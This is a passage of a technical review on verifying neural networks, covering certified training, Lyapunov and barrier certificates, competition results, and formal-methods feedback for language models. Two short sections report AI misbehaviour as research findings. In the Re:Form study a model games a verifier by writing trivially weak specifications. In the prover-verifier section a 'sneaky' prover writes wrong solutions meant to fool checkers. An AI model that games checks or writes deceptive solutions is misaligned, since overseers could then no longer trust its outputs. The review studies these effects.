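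Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues verified networks small enough for a verifier to prove many cases without certified training. In larger networks, internal structure largely determines whether a proof finishes in time.

### Undecided units

Most of these networks consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The unit is linear on either side of zero, and computers solve linear problems quickly. Verification becomes harder when a unit's sum is positive for some inputs in the region and negative for others.

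Suppose a unit computes x₁ − x₂ + b, with both inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. If b = 0.3, the sum lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the unit is always active and the verifier can treat it as ordinary addition. If b = 0.1, the sum lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so the unit is undecided and the verifier may have to split the problem into two cases, one for each sign. With k undecided units there are up to 2^k cases, which is 1,024 for ten units and more than a billion for thirty.

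Verifiers avoid most of these cases with a method called branch and bound. They first compute a quick bound on the network's output. If the bound is too loose to settle the claim, they split the problem in two at one undecided unit, bound each half, and repeat until they have settled every branch. This works well on many networks, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that proving even simple properties is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely.

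The number of undecided units depends on how the network computes its outputs, and not only on what the outputs are. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a tool called ReluSplitter that makes networks harder to verify without changing their outputs. The unit with b = 0.3 shows how this is possible. Any number a equals ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a), so on this region the unit's output is the same as

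ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + 0.3

One unit that was always active has become two undecided ones.

Training can reduce the share of undecided units in a network. Mao and colleagues estimated this share by feeding in 50 slightly altered copies of an image and counting the units that switched between on and off. Adversarial and certified training both left far fewer undecided units than ordinary training. At a perturbation radius of 0.1, the basic form of certified training left about a third as many as a strong adversarial method.

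### Training on a bound

The methods described so far train on the worst input that a search finds, so they may underestimate the worst-case loss. Certified training instead computes an upper bound on the loss over the whole region and minimises that bound.

Suppose the vehicle must brake by at least 3 metres per second squared whenever the obstacle is close. In interval bound propagation (IBP), the trainer starts with the range of each input and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. The unit with b = 0.1 has a sum between −0.1 and 0.3, so its output lies between 0 and 0.3. If the next layer doubles that output, the result lies between 0 and 0.6. If the final range for braking is 2.1 to 6, the worst case is 0.9 below the required 3, and the trainer changes the weights to reduce that shortfall.

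An attack on the same network might find an input where it brakes by 2.8, a shortfall of 0.2. The largest true shortfall is between 0.2 and 0.9. Once training raises the lower end of the range to 3, the rule is proved for the whole region without splitting any cases.

Most of the research is on image classifiers, where the rule is that the correct label must score higher than every other label. The trainer computes a lower bound on the difference between the correct label's score and each other label's score, then uses these bounds in the usual classification loss.

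At the start of training, the ranges are so wide that the bound gives little guidance. The trainer therefore begins with a region of zero size, which is just the data point, and widens it gradually. The original version of the method, from 2019, did this over hundreds of passes through the data. It also shifted the objective from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss by lowering κ from 1 to 0 in

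κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss)

Later researchers dropped this shift as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues found that it was crucial for getting the best results from the older methods.

IBP takes little compute because it treats every range separately, but this also makes its bounds loose. If x lies between 1 and 2, then x − x is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they could vary independently, so it gives a range from 1 − 2 = −1 to 2 − 1 = 1. The same kind of error occurs throughout a network because the units in a layer share their inputs, and it grows exponentially with the number of layers. Training on the bound therefore favours weights that keep the intervals tight, which leaves the network less freedom to fit the data.

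### Tighter bounds and mixed losses

One response is to compute better bounds. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the earlier layers, then bounds the final output with linear functions of earlier values, which lets x − x cancel to 0. It gradually returns to plain intervals during training.

However, training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mao and colleagues could certify 35.3 per cent of images after training with plain intervals and 32.6 per cent after training with CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds, when each colour value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 2 steps, CROWN-IBP did slightly better, with 57.1 per cent against 56.0.

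Mao and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute this to the shape of the loss. A linear method bounds each undecided ReLU from below with a straight line, and the best line depends on whether the unit's input range extends further above or below zero. For a range of −0.19 to 0.21 it might choose y = x, and for −0.21 to 0.19 it might choose y = 0. A tiny change in the weights can therefore switch the line and make the final bound jump, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of the next step. Interval bounds are looser, but they change smoothly enough for gradient descent to make steady progress.

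The most successful recent methods train on a loss that is no longer a true upper bound. SABR first uses an attack to find a bad input, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. If the full region has a radius of 0.1, the small box might have a radius of 0.01. MTL-IBP computes the losses from the attack and from the bound and mixes them:

α · (loss from the bound) + (1 − α) · (loss from the attack)

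In the braking example, with α = 0.1, this gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The attack underestimates the worst case and the bound overestimates it, so a mixture can be closer to the true value than either. But a low mixed loss doesn't prove that the network meets the specification, so a verifier still has to check it after training.

These methods also put less pressure on the network to keep its intervals tight. Mao and colleagues measured tightness by comparing the interval bounds with nearly exact ones. For small regions, the networks with the loosest intervals had the highest certified accuracy. They found no clear pattern for large regions, where relaxing the pressure carelessly could make the results worse.

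### The cost in accuracy

The next table gives the share of test images that networks labelled correctly, and the share for which a verifier proved that the label stays correct. The figures for ordinary training come from Mao and colleagues, and those for MTL-IBP come from Ladner and colleagues. TinyImageNet contains photographs of 200 kinds of object.

| Images and largest change | Correct, ordinary training | Correct, MTL-IBP | Proved, MTL-IBP |
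|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3 | 83.5 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3 | 57.2 | 35.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0 | 41.2 | 27.8 |

A change of 2/255 is too small for most people to notice. Getting proofs for two thirds of the photographs at that radius lowers accuracy by about 8 percentage points. At 8/255 the network mislabels more than four photographs in ten, which is too many for most applications. Accuracy falls much less on easy tasks. For the digits at a radius of 0.1, the network with proofs for 98.52 per cent of the images labelled 99.16 per cent correctly, compared with 99.50 per cent for ordinary training.

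An engineer can trade accuracy for proofs by changing settings such as α. Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing single configurations is therefore misleading, so they searched for each method's best trade-offs. At a radius of 8/255, methods from 2019 and 2020 were still among the best for some trade-offs, so later work has brought little progress there. At smaller radii, SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly better than the older methods.

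Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test set. Every method did worse when the settings were chosen on separate data, so published figures are somewhat too high as estimates of performance on new images.

Verification still takes a lot of computing time after certified training. Verifying the SABR networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours and left the best trade-offs unchanged. A wider version of the MTL-IBP network in the first row of the table was more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but the verifier proved robustness for only 60.3 per cent of images and ran out of time on another 14.3 per cent. For the narrower network, 6.6 per cent were undecided. The wider network may be at least as robust as the narrower one, but these results are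 not enough to tell.

### Proofs about a whole control loop

The rules above concern single decisions. Kessler and colleagues wanted to prove that their gliding drone eventually reaches its target and stays there. Researchers can prove this kind of property with a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state a number V that is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, from every state, the system must approach the target.

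For example, if a vehicle halves its distance from a line at each step and V is the distance squared, V falls from 4 to 1 to 0.25. For the drone, V would have to combine height with vertical speed, because the drone may move away from the path for a moment while it is still levelling out. The claim to verify is then about one step at a time:

for every state x in the region X except the target, V(next state) < V(x)

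Like the static rules, this is a "for all" formula, but the next state depends on the equations of motion as well as the network.

The condition has been checked only inside X, and the vehicle might leave X. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) therefore certifies only the states where V is below some value c. The engineer chooses c low enough that V is above c at every state outside X that the vehicle could reach in one step. Since V only falls, a vehicle that starts with V below c can never leave X. These states form a certified region of attraction.

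Finding V by hand is difficult for complicated systems, so researchers train a second network to compute it. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train the controller and V together. In the first stage, they sample states from inside and outside the region where the controller seems to work, and simulate trajectories to decide how far to enlarge the training region. In the second stage, they use gradient search to look for states where V fails to fall. They add these counterexamples to the training data, and repeat the search and training until the search has found none for some time. A verifier then checks the condition everywhere in the region except a small area around the target, where V may not behave perfectly.

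For a cart balancing a pole, controllers trained with only the first stage brought every sampled trajectory to the target, but the verifier could not certify any of them as stable. With both stages, it certified the controller in every run. The second stage alone also failed, because counterexamples accumulated faster than training could remove them.

Verification time rose steeply with the number of state variables:

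| System | State variables | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple systems such as a pendulum | 2 | proved to approach the target | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | proved to approach the target | 21 hours |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | proved never to leave the region | 58 hours |
| Drone moving in three dimensions | 12 | no proof | n/a |

For the six-variable drone, the verifier checked only a very thin band at the edge of the region, which shows that the drone cannot leave the region but not that it settles at the target. For the twelve-variable drone, Li and colleagues simulated more than a million flights, and all of them reached the target, but a long enough search still found states where V did not decrease. On the two-variable systems, an older solver took between two minutes and eleven hours, so the tools have improved a great deal. Verification remains difficult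 because the condition multiplies the slope of V by the system's motion, and verifiers can bound such products only loosely.

A barrier function proves safety in a similar way. It is zero or positive in states from which the system can stay safe and negative in unsafe ones, and the proof shows that it never drops from the first group to the second. Suppose the vehicle drives straight at the obstacle and can brake by 3 metres per second squared. With d for the distance and v for the speed, one barrier function is

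d − 2 − v²/6

The last term is the braking distance. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle must begin braking about 6.2 metres from the obstacle to stop 2 metres short of it. Under a rule based only on the current distance, the vehicle would count as safe at 3 metres, when it is already too late to stop.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies certified training to this problem. The usual procedure alternates between training on sampled states and running a verifier. In this method, the loss is a bound over whole sets of states, so a loss of zero is a proof and no separate verification is needed. The method uses zonotopes, shapes that preserve some of the relations between variables that intervals lose. Over large regions, plain intervals often give bounds too wide to prove anything, according to *Learning Robust Control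 Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026).

### Building the constraint into the network

BarrierNet's last layer solves a small optimisation problem to choose an action that satisfies the barrier constraints and is close to the one the earlier layers propose. This avoids the search for a proof about the weights. *Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2023) uses this method to enforce formulas in signal temporal logic.

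In a simplified case, the network directly sets the speed u at which the vehicle approaches the obstacle. The constraint is

u ≤ p · (d − 2)

With p = 1, the vehicle may approach at 3 metres per second from 5 metres away, at 0.5 from 2.5 metres away, and not at all from 2 metres. If the earlier layers propose 2 metres per second at a distance of 2.5 metres, the last layer outputs 0.5. A larger p lets the vehicle slow down later. Training can adjust p as well as the weights because the optimisation is differentiable. The earlier layers can therefore learn to work with the constraint, unlike those of a controller whose safety filter is added only after training.

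When the specification sets a deadline, the constraint tightens over time. To be within 1 metre of the goal after 20 seconds, the vehicle might have to stay within 7 − 0.3t metres of it at every time t. That allows 7 metres at the start, 4 metres after 10 seconds and 1 metre at the end. Training can adjust how this limit changes over time too, as long as it still ends at 1 metre.

The guarantee holds for any weights, so the number of undecided ReLU units no longer matters. The guarantee depends instead on the model of the vehicle. The engineer must know the equations of motion, and it must be possible to satisfy the formula from every starting state. If the brakes are too weak to meet the constraint, the last layer has no valid action to choose. The theory also requires the constraint to hold at every instant, but the layer solves its problem only at intervals and holds the action constant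 in between. For example, suppose p = 3 and the vehicle makes two decisions per second. At 3 metres from the obstacle, the layer allows a speed of 3 metres per second, so half a second later the vehicle is only 1.5 metres away. This cannot happen with p = 1.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

In July 2026, 13 tools took part in the annual verification competition, which runs every tool on the same problems with fixed time limits. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 cases, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 and found counterexamples in the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

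The size of the network is a poor guide to the difficulty of the proof, as the winner's results on some of the problems show:

| Problem | Weights in the network | Cases | Settled, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100 |
| Lyapunov condition for a drone | 275 | 80 | 100 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 100 |
| Photographs, VGG16 network | 138 million | 18 | 100 |
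| Photographs, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5 |
| Photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5 |

The ACAS Xu cases once took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The winner now settles many of them in about two seconds each. VGG16 is a full-size image classifier from 2014, but it was tested on only 18 cases, some of which allowed just one pixel to change. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG16 but much harder to verify. They contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and every pixel could change. The organisers of that problem had also removed the images that a simple method could already verify.

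The drone in the second row has six state variables, like the one that took Li and colleagues 58 hours. The cases here are easier because each covers only a random ring of states and a small ReLU network replaces the drone's equations of motion. The 80 cases together had a time limit of about 35 minutes. The proofs apply to the real drone only to the extent that the small network predicts its motion correctly.

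Certified training has also produced some of the hardest verification problems. Ladner and colleagues included 60 cases from the six MTL-IBP networks, choosing many because they had taken a long time or timed out before. The winner settled 38 of them. Certified training makes proofs possible for networks that would otherwise be out of reach, but verification time is again the bottleneck for the most accurate certified networks.

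A proof can also be wrong because of errors in the program that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track returned at least one incorrect result or invalid counterexample, including the winner, which returned one. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, far more than any other tool. Hardly any of the images in those cases have known counterexamples, so a false proof would not be detected there, and ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

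## Can language models be trained on formal specifications?

Researchers do train language models on formal specifications, but they check the text that the model writes, one output at a time. No verifier comes close to proving a formula for a whole region of inputs on a network as large as Llama-2-7B, which is a small language model by today's standards. The transformers in the 2026 verification competition had fewer than 80,000 weights, and Llama-2-7B has about 100,000 times as many. It is also unclear how to define the region, since prompts are text and have no upper and lower bounds.

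Training also has to work differently, because no gradient can be computed from the formula back through the generated text to the weights. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), software picks one at random according to these probabilities, and this repeats until the text is complete. A small change in the weights alters the probabilities, but any given text still either satisfies the formula or does not. The trainer therefore usually converts the text into a symbolic form, such as an automaton, and runs a checker on it. The result serves as a reward, or as a preference between two texts, and fine-tuning makes the better texts more probable.

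### Ranking plans with a model checker

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, asked Llama-2-7B for driving instructions, such as the steps for turning right at a traffic light. The model then rephrased its steps in a fixed vocabulary of observations ("car from left") and actions ("turn right"), and a parser turned them into an automaton. A second automaton, the world model, describes how lights, cars and pedestrians can change. A model checker, which explores every sequence of events that the two automata allow together, tested each plan against 15 traffic rules in linear temporal logic. One of them was equivalent to

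G (turn right → ¬(car from left ∨ pedestrian at right))

or "never turn right while a car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right".

The original model's plan was to go on green, look for a car from the left, look for a pedestrian on the right, and then turn. The checker found that this plan fails if the light turns red and a car arrives from the left while the vehicle is looking for pedestrians, because the vehicle doesn't look left again before turning. After fine-tuning, the model wrote a plan in which the vehicle checks for cars and pedestrians together just before turning, and this plan satisfied every rule.

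To fine-tune the model, the researchers sampled several plans for each task, counted the rules that each plan satisfied, and collected about 3,000 pairs of a better and a worse plan. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to increase

log [P(better) ÷ P₀(better)] − log [P(worse) ÷ P₀(worse)]

P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a plan, and P₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. The rules only determine which plan counts as better. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60 per cent to just above 90 per cent, and also rose on driving tasks outside the training data.

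At 90 per cent compliance, a plan breaks one or two of the 15 rules on average. The count also weights all rules equally, so a plan that turns into pedestrians but obeys every other rule ranks above a plan with two minor faults. One rule requires only that the vehicle eventually stop after a pedestrian appears, so stopping at the next junction satisfies it.

If a plan passes every rule, the proof covers everything that can happen in the world model, assuming each action succeeds. The proof does not cover the next plan the language model writes, even for the same request. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that the safety of these models is probabilistic because their outputs are random.

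Later methods use the checker's results in other ways. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024) keeps only the plans that satisfy every rule and trains the model to imitate them. *LAD-VF* (2025) revises the prompts instead of the model's weights. Its loss is the share of rules broken, so a plan that breaks 3 of 15 rules has a loss of 0.2.

For rules that exist only in plain language, *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) has a language model judge whether a plan complies, and trains a small network on model-checker results to predict when that judgement is right. The network's predictions were more than 90 per cent accurate in each of four driving and navigation settings. The method gives a probability rather than a proof. Its use of "safe" is also unusual, because a plan that breaks a rule counts as safe if the language model correctly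 says that it does.

### Consistency among stated facts

A gradient can pass through the formula if training uses the model's probabilities before any token is picked. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) ask the model yes-or-no questions and use the probability of "yes" to compute semantic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the whole formula is true.

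For the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 for "flower" and 0.5 for "mortal". Only the combination of "flower" and "not mortal" breaks the rule. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the loss is −log 0.55, or 0.60. Training could reduce this loss by making the model less sure that a daffodil is a flower, the same shortcut as with the ravens. A factual version of the formula prevents this by also requiring the first statement to have its known truth value, which here is true. Then only "yes" to both statements is acceptable, with probability 0.45 and a loss of 0.80.

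Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on simple facts and rules about everyday things and tested it on facts kept out of training. In the table, "implication" is the share of rules with a true "if" part whose conclusion the model also accepted. "Negation" is how often the model gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The average also includes three other scores.

| Fine-tuned on | Correct facts | Implication | Negation | Average of six scores |
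|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Facts, without a formula | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Negation formula | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Implication formula | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Both formulas | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The model trained on the implication formula was almost always right about the facts, but it nearly always gave a statement and its negation the same answer. That formula doesn't cover negated statements. The model trained on both formulas did fairly well on everything, but was less accurate about the facts than the first model.

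A model can also be consistent without being right. Another score measures how often the model accepts a conclusion after accepting the "if" part, whether or not either is true. The model trained on facts alone scored 0.76 on this measure, the same as the model trained on both formulas, although it did far worse on the facts themselves.

Anyone can check a particular set of answers against the rules, but this training doesn't guarantee that answers to other questions, or to the same question reworded, will follow them. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the prompt's format. The method also needs correct rules.

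### Rewards from plan, proof and program checkers

Reinforcement learning can use a checker's result directly as a reward. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, trained small language models to write robot plans for tasks such as stacking blocks and tightening nuts. Each task has a temporal constraint, for example that the robot must tighten nut 1 before nut 2. A formal verifier puts each plan in one of five categories:

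| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | −1 |
| Contains an impossible step | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| Breaks the safety constraint | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Safe, but misses the goal | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Succeeds | 1 |

Within a range, a plan scores higher if it gets closer to the goal. The model writes four plans per task, and training compares them with each other. If they score −1, −0.5, −0.5 and 1, the trainer subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training then makes plans like the last one more likely and plans like the others less likely. If all four score the same, they provide no training signal.

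Xu and colleagues first trained the models to imitate verified plans. This raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, from 0 to 59.0 per cent of 200 test cases. It had scored 0 mainly because it used the wrong format. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 70.5 per cent, and the share of plans with an impossible step fell by the same amount, from 36.5 to 25.0 per cent. Violations of the safety constraint stayed at 0.5 per cent, so reinforcement learning did not measurably make the plans safer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 26.5 and 31.0 per cent of cases, but they had no training on these tasks and had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

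The choice of training examples had a clearer effect on safety. The researchers kept a constraint only if it ruled out the first plan a conventional planner found but left another verified plan possible. This guards against vacuous satisfaction, where a plan meets a constraint that made no difference to it. They also built a comparison training set in which half the constraints made no difference to the plan. A model that imitated plans from this mixed set broke a constraint in 6 of the 112 test plans that reached the goal, compared with 1 of 119 when every training constraint mattered.

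In a test with a desktop robot arm, the verifier accepted 19 of 30 plans. The arm completed 14 of those 19 and failed at the other five because it placed blocks imprecisely or could not reach high enough. The arm never ran the rejected plans, so protection came from checking every plan before use.

A model that plans well in the domains it was trained on may fail in new ones. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on ten planning domains. It wrote valid plans for 82.9 per cent of new problems in those domains, but for none of the 500 problems in two other domains. After reinforcement learning with a plan checker, it still solved none of the 500. The reward may have been less useful because it scored unreadable output (0) higher than a readable plan with an impossible step (−0.1).

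**Proofs** need no translation, because a model can write them in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as stated is true, even if the model is unreliable. Rewarding only complete proofs gives the model little guidance on hard problems, so *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also rewards individual proof steps, based on where Lean reports the first error. It also adjusts the whole-proof reward for difficulty by subtracting the average reward over several attempts. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, a failed attempt gets −0.75 when six of eight attempts succeed, but −0.125 when only one does.

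**Programs** raise a further problem because someone has to write the specification that the program must meet. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. *SpecRL* (2026) gives the example of a program that returns the largest number in a list of natural numbers. If the specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list, a program that returns the sum of the list also satisfies it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that a correct program can fail verification if it lacks the intermediate statements that the verifier needs.

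Models learn to exploit weak conditions when they write the specification themselves. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model rewarded for writing specifications that Dafny could prove about existing code began to write ones so weak that they passed trivially. The researchers added a reward based on whether one specification logically implies another. SpecRL instead uses tests to reward specifications for completeness. For the list 3 and 5, for instance, a test could check whether the specification rules out the answer 8, which the condition above allows.

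### Are checkable outputs easier for people to check?

The closest evidence on readability comes from work that used a second language model as the checker and had no formula. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

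The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

The alternative, checkability training, pairs a large model, called the prover, with a verifier that used about a thousandth as much pretraining compute. The verifier learns to rate correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover earns a reward for solutions that the verifier rates highly, but they must be correct when it is told to be "helpful" and incorrect when it is told to be "sneaky". In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and her father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution multiplies 3 by 5 to get Shawna's age and concludes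 that the father is 75, when he is 45. The verifier's next round of training includes such solutions, which makes the same trick less likely to work again.

After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as the original model's solutions. The model kept about half the accuracy gain that training for correct answers alone had produced. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

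The result comes from one set of fairly easy problems with known answers, and from people who had less than a minute to read each solution. Training worked badly when the verifier was made much smaller or as large as the prover. The paper also reports that sneaky solutions became harder for people to spot, but this finding comes from a pilot with ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it. A high rating from the verifier is only a prediction that a solution is correct, and an incorrect solution may fool the verifier.

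In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) train one model, the solver, only to get the right answer, and another, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that a smaller verifier can check. The solver was right on 57.0 per cent of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9 per cent, while a single model trained in roughly the 2024 way reached 22.3 per cent. Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of that gap may have arisen because the single model could not reason before writing its solution. The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but nobody tested whether people found them easier to check. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, even if it uses entirely different steps, so a reader who follows every line may still not know how the solver found the answer.

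## Does training on a specification make the network's internal computation easier to understand?

A formula restricts what a network does but not how it does it. Many behaviours satisfy the same formula, and many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. There is therefore no general reason to expect training on a formula to make a network's internal computation easier to understand, though it might do so in practice.

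### Many networks satisfy one formula

An engineer who knows only that a controller satisfies the formula cannot tell which computation it contains. For example, one controller for the vehicle in the yard might slow down and pass the obstacle at 2.2 metres, while another keeps its speed and makes a wide detour, never coming closer than 8 metres. Both reach the goal within 20 seconds, so both satisfy the formula. The first has to trade off speed against distance at every step, while the second may only need to detect the obstacle early and turn.

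Two networks can also produce the same driving through different internal computations. Suppose the braking depends on the distance d to the obstacle. In one network, a hidden unit outputs d. In another, one unit outputs d + v and a second outputs d − v, where v is the speed, and the next layer takes half their sum to recover d. The ReLU doesn't change either unit's output if v is smaller than d. Both networks drive identically, so they have the same logical loss, but an engineer searching for a unit that tracks distance will find it only in the first.

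Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) warn in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks with similar training and performance may have learned quite different weights. But when the researchers trained 151 small transformers from different random seeds to output the largest of four numbers, the same description of the mechanism fitted all of them.

Even a complete specification may reveal little about a network's mechanism. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two permutations of five objects into one. The specification is complete because each of the 14,400 possible inputs has exactly one right answer. Yet two earlier groups of researchers had described different algorithms inside such networks, and both had missed some of the structure that Wu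 and colleagues then found.

### Why training might still help

One argument is that the objective rewards the network for tracking the quantities in the formula. A vehicle that has to stay 2 metres from an obstacle must respond to distance, and a unit that outputs something like d − 2 would be a convenient way to do so. However, the second network above responds to distance without such a unit. A network trained to copy a careful driver also needs to respond to distance, so finding a distance unit in a network trained on the formula would be little evidence that the formula produced it, unless the two networks were compared.

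The other argument is that training for easier proofs may remove needless complexity. Certified training leaves fewer undecided ReLU units, and in a region with no undecided units the network is a single linear function. For example, the braking might equal 8 − 1.5d + 0.9v throughout the region, so each extra metre of distance d reduces the braking by 1.5. Undecided units split the region between several such functions.

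The network is simpler in this sense, but only within one region at a time. For an image classifier, a region is a small cube of inputs around one photograph. The linear function in that region has a separate coefficient for every pixel, and the function differs from one photograph to the next.

### An agent rewarded with STL robustness

The most direct evidence comes from *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (Curry and Speranzon, 2026). Curry and Speranzon trained a transformer to play a simple game on a screen. Its only reward, given at the end of each 195-step game, was the STL robustness of a formula. In one version, the agent had to be in a green square at some moment between steps 92 and 165. In another, it also had to stay out of a red square throughout. The agent had no clock, but a square in the image was filled during the time window and empty otherwise.

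After training, they recorded 250 games and examined the network's embeddings. An early layer converts each observation into an embedding, which is a list of 256 numbers. They wanted to know whether the embeddings form a stratified space, which is made of pieces with different dimensions. For example, if a room opens onto a narrow corridor, the room is two-dimensional and the corridor is nearly one-dimensional. One can estimate the dimension around a point by counting its neighbours within a radius r. If doubling r multiplies the count by four, the dimension is about 2, and if it doubles the count, the dimension is about 1.

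In the first game, the embeddings formed two clouds arranged roughly like the halves of an hourglass. A statistical test found that the space was not smooth near the neck. In the second game, the shape was similar, but the test ran out of memory, so Curry and Speranzon consider that evidence weaker. They interpret the neck as a narrow passage that the agent must pass through to win.

The study does not show that the STL reward shaped the embeddings, because it had no comparison agent trained on a different reward. One cloud contains the images with a filled square and the other contains those with an empty square. Curry and Speranzon call this split unsurprising, and an agent trained on any other reward would see the same difference on the screen. Curry and Speranzon also cite earlier work that found stratified embeddings in other networks, including language models, so networks can develop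 this kind of structure without being trained on a formula. Even if the reward did produce the hourglass, the hourglass shape would not explain how the network chooses a move.

### Input gradients of robust networks

There is much more evidence about adversarial robustness. It is also a formal specification, requiring the label to stay the same for every image in a cube around the original image, so adversarial training is a form of property-driven training. But this specification covers small changes to pixels, and the results may not carry over to rules about distances and deadlines.

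Researchers often examine these networks through their input gradients. For each pixel, they compute how much the score for a label such as "dog" would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, and they plot the results as a map. Several studies have reported that the maps of adversarially trained networks follow visible features, such as the dog's outline, more closely than those of ordinary networks. Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* that these studies mostly used small images and showed maps for only a few of them.

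They compared four training methods on larger photographs of ten kinds of object: ordinary training, adversarial training, Jacobian regularisation (which penalises large input gradients) and their own method. Their method adds random noise to the image and penalises changes in the network's units, including the hidden ones. The table gives the percentage of images that two networks labelled correctly, with and without an attack.

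| Training | PreResNet10 | PreResNet10, attacked | VGG19 | VGG19, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 0 | 96.2 | 2 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 90.2 | 47 | 92.9 | 15 |
| Noise penalty | 90.0 | 49 | 93.1 | 13 |
| Adversarial | 79.2 | 58 | 94.1 | 42 |

Moshe and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks were more interpretable than ordinary ones, and that networks trained with the noise penalty were more interpretable still. Networks trained with Jacobian regularisation were about as interpretable as adversarially trained ones. The VGG19 network trained with the noise penalty resisted far fewer attacks than the adversarially trained one, so interpretability, as measured here, does not always increase with adversarial robustness.

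The measure is open to question, partly because no person had to use the maps. A computer scored them on three criteria: whether they stay stable when the image changes slightly, whether the highlighted pixels affect the network's score, and whether only a few pixels are highlighted. The noise penalty also trains for something close to the first criterion, so part of that method's advantage may come from the choice of criteria.

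Training for provable robustness can remove useful features. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the parts of a network that a robustness proof depends on. A verifier computes a range for each unit in the last hidden layer. Their program repeatedly disconnects the units that seem least important and checks whether the proof still holds, until only a small set is left. They then plotted the input gradients of the most important unit.

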